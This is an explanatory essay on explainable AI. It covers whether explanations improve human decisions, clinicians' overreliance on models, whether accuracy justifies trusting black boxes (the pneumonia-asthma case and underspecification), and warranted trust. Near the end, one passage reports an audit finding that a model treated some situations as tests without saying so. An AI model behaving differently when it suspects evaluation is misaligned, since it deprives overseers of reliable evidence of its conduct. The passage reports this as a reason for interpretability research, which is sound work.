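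When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above, although the uncertainty range for that estimate included zero. No study varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. The study by Bansal and colleagues is a reason for caution, because its participants got feedback and beat the model, but did equally well without explanations.

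Berger and colleagues also cite a criticism that many experiments are unfair because even a perfect reasoner could not find the right answer from the information given. Low scores in such experiments are weak evidence about people's judgement. But many real users are in a similar position. A doctor, for example, may not learn for months whether a prediction was right.

### What the larger reviews find

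*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of yes-or-no decisions. People performed 0.52 standard deviations better with an AI system's predictions and explanations than with no help, and 0.09 better than with predictions alone (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the 0.09 gain from explanations is about one point.

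Even this gain may be overestimated. It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns about bias, and 0.05 in the most reliable studies, where it was not statistically significant. The gain did not differ significantly between explanations that listed influential features, those that gave similar examples, and those that described what would have changed the prediction.

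Explanations are more clearly associated with trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust across 90 studies. Together, the two reviews suggest that explanations often make people trust a system more without making their decisions much better, though the reviews cover different studies. Both mostly concern explanations of individual predictions, so they don't rule out larger benefits from a simple model that people can read in full.

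### Do experts do better?

Medical studies report more favourable results, but not all of them isolate the effect of explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews studies with clinicians. In 24 of 33 assessments, explanations were found to increase trust or confidence, and 23 of 34 studies found better diagnoses or similar benefits. Some of those studies compared doctors who had an AI system and explanations with doctors who had neither. One such comparison reported a rise in accuracy from 82.5% to 88.5%, which could come entirely from the AI's predictions.

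There is some direct evidence that explanations improve judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, describes an experiment that gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. With explanations, they were better overall at accepting the correct recommendations and rejecting the incorrect ones. The review also notes that overreliance was sometimes a problem, particularly when clinicians found an explanation very reassuring or were short of time.

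Expertise does not prevent overreliance. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision aid suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. Their confidence did not vary with the aid's accuracy. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians agreed with a model's predictions 86% of the time on average, and the more experienced ones agreed more. The cases the model got wrong seemed harder for people too, so clinicians might have made some of these errors without the model.

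Nicolson and colleagues measured the effect of explanations separately from that of predictions. Nine sonographers and a trainee doctor in obstetrics estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with explanations as well. The explanations compared parts of each scan with similar images from the model's training, much as the bird-recognition model described earlier does.

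| | Alone | With predictions | With explanations too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |

In this study, reliance counted as appropriate if clinicians relied on the model when its estimate was better than their own and did not when it was worse. Seeing the model's predictions significantly reduced clinicians' error, but adding explanations made no further significant difference. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, and these clinicians would have done better if they had deferred to it more. With explanations, underreliance was about twice as common as overreliance.

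The effect of explanations varied widely between clinicians. With explanations, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some became more accurate and others less. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, but clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to have improved (r = −0.74 between their rating and the change in error). A hospital might therefore let each clinician try the explanations and then choose whether to keep them, though a correlation among ten people is a weak basis for that policy.

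## Is high accuracy a good enough reason to trust a model?

The sonographers who estimated the ages of fetuses would have made smaller errors if they had used the model's answers. A hospital could conclude that its staff should defer to the model whether or not they understand it. That conclusion is sound only if the model's measured accuracy is good evidence of how well it will perform on the hospital's own patients.

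### The argument from reliability

The case for trusting an accurate black box has three premises:

1. People are justified in trusting a source of answers if it is reliable.
2. They can test its reliability without understanding how it works.
3. Medicine already works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood.

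A black box that passes good tests would then deserve the same trust as a drug that passes good trials. Refusing to use it can also do harm. If it finds 95 of every 100 cancers and the best readable model finds 90, a clinic that insists on the readable model misses five more in every 100. A convincing explanation also doesn't guarantee that a treatment is good. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, but trials later showed that the theory was false.

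Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a version of this argument called computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm produces trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence for its reliability comes from outside the algorithm. Researchers can compare its results with known solutions and experimental data, check that the results hold when the model is changed, look at how well similar methods have worked, and consult experts. On this view, hospital staff could trust a chemotherapy dose from a system backed by such evidence even if nobody can trace the calculation.

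The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether interpretability should be a goal at all. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises Krishnan's argument that the term is poorly defined and that people want interpretability mainly as a means to other things, such as fairness and reliability. Tracing how an input activated a neural network shows what caused the answer but not why anyone should believe it, just as describing someone's firing neurons would not justify their opinion. *Justifiability and AI* similarly distinguishes the reasons that move an agent to act from the reasons that justify the act.

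Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept. The complaint about vagueness is also much weaker once someone specifies the reader and the task. But the point about justification still holds. A bank that discovers its model rejects people because of their postcode still has to find out whether postcodes predict repayment and whether using them is fair.

### Accuracy is not the same as reliability

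*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) describes reliability as a tendency to give true results across an appropriate range of cases, not just a good record. A score on one set of test cases is only partial evidence of that tendency.

Durán's example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, of which about 1,120 showed people with no convictions and the rest showed people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted. The network reached an AUC of 0.954. Durán says it was right about 95% of the time, but AUC measures ranking, so the share of correct classifications could be different. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result was probably not just memorisation. They also tried to rule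 out differences in lighting, camera angle and clothing.

Durán argues that these results don't justify believing that a particular person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and no body of knowledge connects them to the distance between someone's eyes. The network may have learned to distinguish two collections of photographs very well without learning anything about crime.

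So even a leading defender of trust without transparency does not consider high accuracy sufficient. In a later version of the chapter, Durán divides the evidence for reliability into technical performance, the use of sound scientific knowledge in the algorithm, and scrutiny by the scientific community. This makes the first premise more plausible but the second harder to satisfy, because it is difficult to judge whether a model uses sound science without knowing something about what it uses. Durán and Jongsma count transparency as evidence of reliability and at one point call it necessary though not sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that trust does not require it. Durán also leaves open how to weigh the kinds of evidence when they conflict.

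### When the test data share the mistake

A well-known warning about relying on test scores comes from a 1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Hospitals hoped to admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

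The project was also testing a less accurate system that produced readable rules, and one of them was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. According to a later account, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers took the rule to the doctors at their next meeting, and the doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent patients with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than the other patients.

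As an invented example, suppose 5% of patients with asthma die if they get intensive care and 25% die if they don't, while 11% of other patients die. A model that predicts 5% for patients with asthma will be right in both the training data and the test data, because the patients with asthma in both received intensive care. If a hospital then sends such patients home because their predicted risk is low, a quarter of them will die. Testing the model on another 10,000 records from the same hospitals would only make the researchers more confident in it.

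A defender of black boxes can reply that the model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and that the mistake was using those predictions to decide who needed the care. Researchers should therefore validate a model for the exact decision it will inform. This is good advice, but somebody has to notice that predicting who will die under the usual care differs from deciding who needs it, and here it took a readable rule to show the researchers the difference.

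The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern and knew several ways to correct it. They still kept the networks out of the planned clinical trial because they could not tell what else might be wrong. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. They chose logistic regression instead. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but the researchers could fix that by changing one weight.

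### When equal scores hide different models

In the pneumonia data, any model that predicted well would have learned the misleading pattern. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem, in which the data allow both good and bad models and testing on held-out data cannot tell them apart. The paper calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on that data. These models belong to the Rashomon set, but the concern here is how they behave after the test.

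A simple model of an epidemic illustrates the problem. Early on, the number of infected people I grows according to

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I,

where β is the rate at which each infected person infects others and D is the number of days they stay infectious. The early data determine only the difference β − 1/D, so very different values can fit equally well:

| | β | D | Daily growth rate | Peak infections in a city of one million |
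|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.2 | 10 days | 0.1 | About 153,000 |
| Version 2 | 0.6 | 2 days | 0.1 | About 15,000 |

Both versions match the first weeks of cases, but the peaks they predict differ tenfold. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulations, the version that training produced depended on the arbitrary starting value of D.

This example also shows that a readable model is not necessarily trustworthy. Anyone who knows some calculus can follow the whole epidemic model, but its forecast is still a guess until someone measures how long patients are infectious or how often people meet. Epidemiologists use such outside data to narrow down the possibilities.

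The team found the same problem in neural networks. It trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose more than 20-fold, to 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which classifiers would be most accurate on the pixelated ones.

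In a medical example, ten networks were trained to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They performed similarly on images from familiar cameras but varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data (p = 0.007). Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities for all four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new type. A hospital with that camera could get a better or worse system depending on an arbitrary random number used in training.

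Even with simple models, accuracy on data like the training data can be a poor guide to which model will work best elsewhere. The team built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from people's genes, each using different genetic variants to represent groups of closely related ones. The models did about equally well on British people like those in the training data, and their ranking on this group was only weakly correlated with their ranking on people from other backgrounds (a correlation of 0.135).

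*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) suggests measuring how many different models fit the data well and using that number to help decide how far to trust any one of them. This seems sensible, although data that only one model fits well can still have the same defect as the pneumonia data.

### How far better testing can go

D'Amour and colleagues found all these differences by testing the models' behaviour, without examining the networks' internals. Their results are therefore evidence against relying on ordinary test scores, but also evidence that better tests can find faults in a black box. They recommend stress tests, such as measuring performance separately for different groups of people, using data from new settings, and changing one detail of an input to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. They also suggest that training models to have the right properties need not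 reduce their accuracy on ordinary tests.

Testing a model where people will use it is especially important. Durán and Jongsma point out that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at hospitals in New York and Copenhagen. A hospital can run a new system silently alongside its doctors for a few months before anyone acts on the results. This would probably expose a problem with a new camera, but it would not expose the asthma problem, because the doctors would keep sending patients with asthma to intensive care.

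A clinical trial that let the model influence treatment could expose the flaw, but only after patients had been harmed, which is why the pneumonia researchers would not put the neural networks into their trial. The comparison with aspirin and lithium is weak for a similar reason. Drug trials measure what happens to people who take the drug, while a held-out test only measures whether a model predicts what happened to people treated without it. The third premise therefore supports trust only in black boxes that have been through trials, a much smaller group than those with high test scores.

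Monitoring also works poorly when decisions hide the model's mistakes. A bank that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan. The bank can estimate how often such applicants would repay by approving a small random share of them, but a hospital can't send high-risk patients home at random to test its model.

Accuracy tests can also miss rare, serious errors. If a model makes no serious mistakes in n independent test cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate of serious mistakes is about 3/n by a standard calculation. After 3,000 cases without a serious mistake, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million such cases, all representative of real use. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called such mistakes "statistically insignificant but serious errors", and Durán has proposed further conditions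 on reliability to prevent them. A model with 99.9% accuracy might be excellent for tagging photographs but unacceptable for controlling radiation doses.

### What a readable model adds

Rudin takes the limits of testing as a reason to build readable models from the start. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that research on explaining black boxes has moved away from the needs of real problems and spread serious misconceptions. An explanation that agrees with a black box on 90% of cases describes it wrongly on the other 10%, and a user usually can't tell which cases those are. If it agreed on every case, the user could replace the black box with the explanation.

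Durán and Jongsma share some of this suspicion. When a second algorithm produces a heat map or a tree to explain the first, the user has to trust that the second is right, though it may be just as opaque. In experiments by Lakkaraju and Bastani, misleading explanations led experts to trust a faulty model, which suggests that the danger is real.

A model that people can read directly avoids this problem, but Durán and Jongsma suspect that insisting on such models may defeat the purpose of using AI. That depends on how much accuracy is lost. The loss is often small for data in tables and large for photographs and language.

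For pneumonia, the loss was small. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to a data set of 14,199 patients from the original project and trained an additive model that included the combined effects of some pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857 on the 4,352 patients held out for testing, compared with 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk, and an expert could delete it or redraw it to show a higher one. Deleting a graph doesn't shift the model's average prediction, because the team centred each graph on zero.

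The team also found suspicious graphs in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. Removing such patterns can lower the model's score on held-out data, because the held-out data contains them too. A search that accepted only changes that improved the score would therefore put them back.

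But reading the model did not tell the team which patterns were real. The risk of death jumped at age 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement or a change in health insurance, and the second might reflect how doctors treat very old patients or be an artefact of the model. Caruana and colleagues warn that their model shows correlations and that its graphs could change if someone added or removed features. Doctors recognised the asthma problem because they already knew that asthma was dangerous. However carefully people read a model, they could miss a fault that contradicts nothing they know, and the apartment-price experiments showed that they can overlook even an obvious one.

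### Trust that depends on the right thing

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to compare trust based on accuracy with trust based on understanding. In its account, people trust a model to do something in particular, called a contract, such as giving correct diagnoses or treating people of different races equally. A model is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep that contract. A person's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it.

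Trust in a model can turn out well without being warranted. Suppose a doctor trusts an accurate model because its screen looks professional. The doctor will usually get good advice, but the trust is unwarranted because the doctor would trust a bad model with the same screen just as much.

Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment to tell the difference:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
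2. Make the model better or worse at keeping the contract.
3. Measure their trust again.

For example, doctors in a simulation might accept 80% of a model's recommendations. If the researchers secretly replace it with a much less accurate model and acceptance falls to 45%, much of the trust was warranted. If acceptance stays at 80%, the doctors were responding to something other than accuracy. The experiment doesn't show whether the doctors trusted the original model the right amount, since people can respond to a change in quality and still accept far too many recommendations. It would also be unfair to test the doctors before they had any chance to notice the change.

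Trust based on accuracy can pass this test. Jacovi and colleagues call it extrinsic trust, and it is warranted only if the evaluation is trustworthy as well as the model. The test cases have to resemble those in which people will rely on the model, the labels have to be right, conditions must not change much over time, and the score has to measure what the contract promises. The pneumonia data failed the last requirement because predicting deaths under intensive care differs from identifying patients who can do without it. The retinal images failed the first requirement when the camera changed.

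The other kind, intrinsic trust, comes from understanding how a model reaches its decisions. The person has to understand the model's real reasoning and have some idea of what good reasoning for the task looks like. A layperson can follow every step of a three-question decision tree for choosing cancer drugs and still have no grounds for trusting it.

When both requirements are met, understanding a model can provide evidence that a test score cannot. A reader may recognise that the model relies on something that will be missing at another hospital, such as the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious moles. Understanding a model can also show when to rely on it. Suppose a credit model is right for 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed applicants, and the two groups are the same size. Its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than a coin toss, but a loan officer who knows about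 the pattern can use the model for salaried applicants. Testing each group separately would also reveal the pattern, but only if someone thought to do so.

Readability cannot add this kind of warrant if designers optimise it separately from the predictions. For example, some models from AGENTIC-IMODELS printed one equation but also used hidden corrections. Damaging those corrections would make the predictions worse but leave the printed equation, and any trust based on reading it, unchanged. A reader could still have warranted trust in such a model, but only from its test results, as with any other black box. By contrast, a reader who checks a rewritten solution from the translator models described earlier can have warranted trust in that one answer.

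### When is accuracy enough?

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that the opacity of medical models is a problem to the extent that it stops them from working in new settings or stops clinicians and machines from making good decisions together. On this view, whether high accuracy is enough depends on how the model is used. The table applies the conditions above to five cases.

| Use | Do people find out about errors? | Cost of an error | Does use resemble the test? | Is accuracy enough? |
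|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting post by postal code | Usually, within days | Low | Yes | Yes |
| Screening retinas with a familiar camera | Often, at later examinations | High | Yes | Yes, with tests on separate groups and continued monitoring |
| Screening retinas with a new camera | Often, at later examinations | High | No | Only after tests with that camera |
| Deciding which pneumonia patients go home | After the harm is done | Very high | No, because the model changes the care | No |
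| Forecasting the peak of a new epidemic | Only when it arrives | Very high | No | No |

If a model's mistakes do little harm, a weak test can be acceptable, because people can learn from the mistakes. When the harm would be serious, a close match between test and use matters more than frequent feedback, since monitoring only catches an error after someone has suffered from it. An understandable model is most valuable where the test matches use poorly and an expert knows enough to spot what will go wrong, as with pneumonia. For the new epidemic, more data on the disease would help more than a simpler formula.

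A doctor can be justified in believing a model's prediction and still not know what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that reliably detects a raised risk of blood infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups accept the prediction and put safety first. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, including this gap between justified belief and justified action. A doctor who knows only that the risk is raised may find it harder to weigh the options than one who also knows which measurements raised it.

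### Systems that nobody can read

The most capable AI systems have no fully readable alternative. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", in an essay quoted by Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth*. The article argues that people do understand the general process by which a language model generates text, and that the real black box is what happens among its connected neurons. Knowing the general process does little to help someone decide whether to believe a particular answer.

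Sometimes people can check the answer without trusting the system. AI systems can now write mathematical proofs in formal languages such as Lean, and a separate program checks that every step follows from the rules. A system that succeeded once in 100 attempts would still be useful, because the checker would reject the 99 failures. Mathematicians still have to trust the checker, which is far simpler than the AI system, and make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. They don't need to know how the system found the proof, or even be able to read it, unless they want to learn from it.

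Few tasks allow such a complete check. Tests can show that a program works in the cases tried, but some wrong programs in the study by Wen and colleagues passed every test the judges wrote. Nobody can prove that a diagnosis is right or that a long-running AI agent will behave well next month, so people have to rely on the system's record. A capable system can make that record less informative. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 described earlier found signs that the model treated some situations as tests without saying so. If a model can recognise a test, its behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. This is one reason to keep studying the inside of networks that no one can read in full.

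Regulators have generally asked for evidence of both performance and some transparency. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which Jacovi and colleagues use as a source of possible contracts, list accuracy and reliability under one heading and explainability under another. The EU's later AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, and transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. It also requires providers to monitor the systems after sale. The US Food and Drug Administration recommended in draft guidance from January 2025 that makers of AI-based medical devices report performance for different groups of patients and plan for monitoring. Neither the Act nor the guidance requires a model simple enough for a person to work through by hand.
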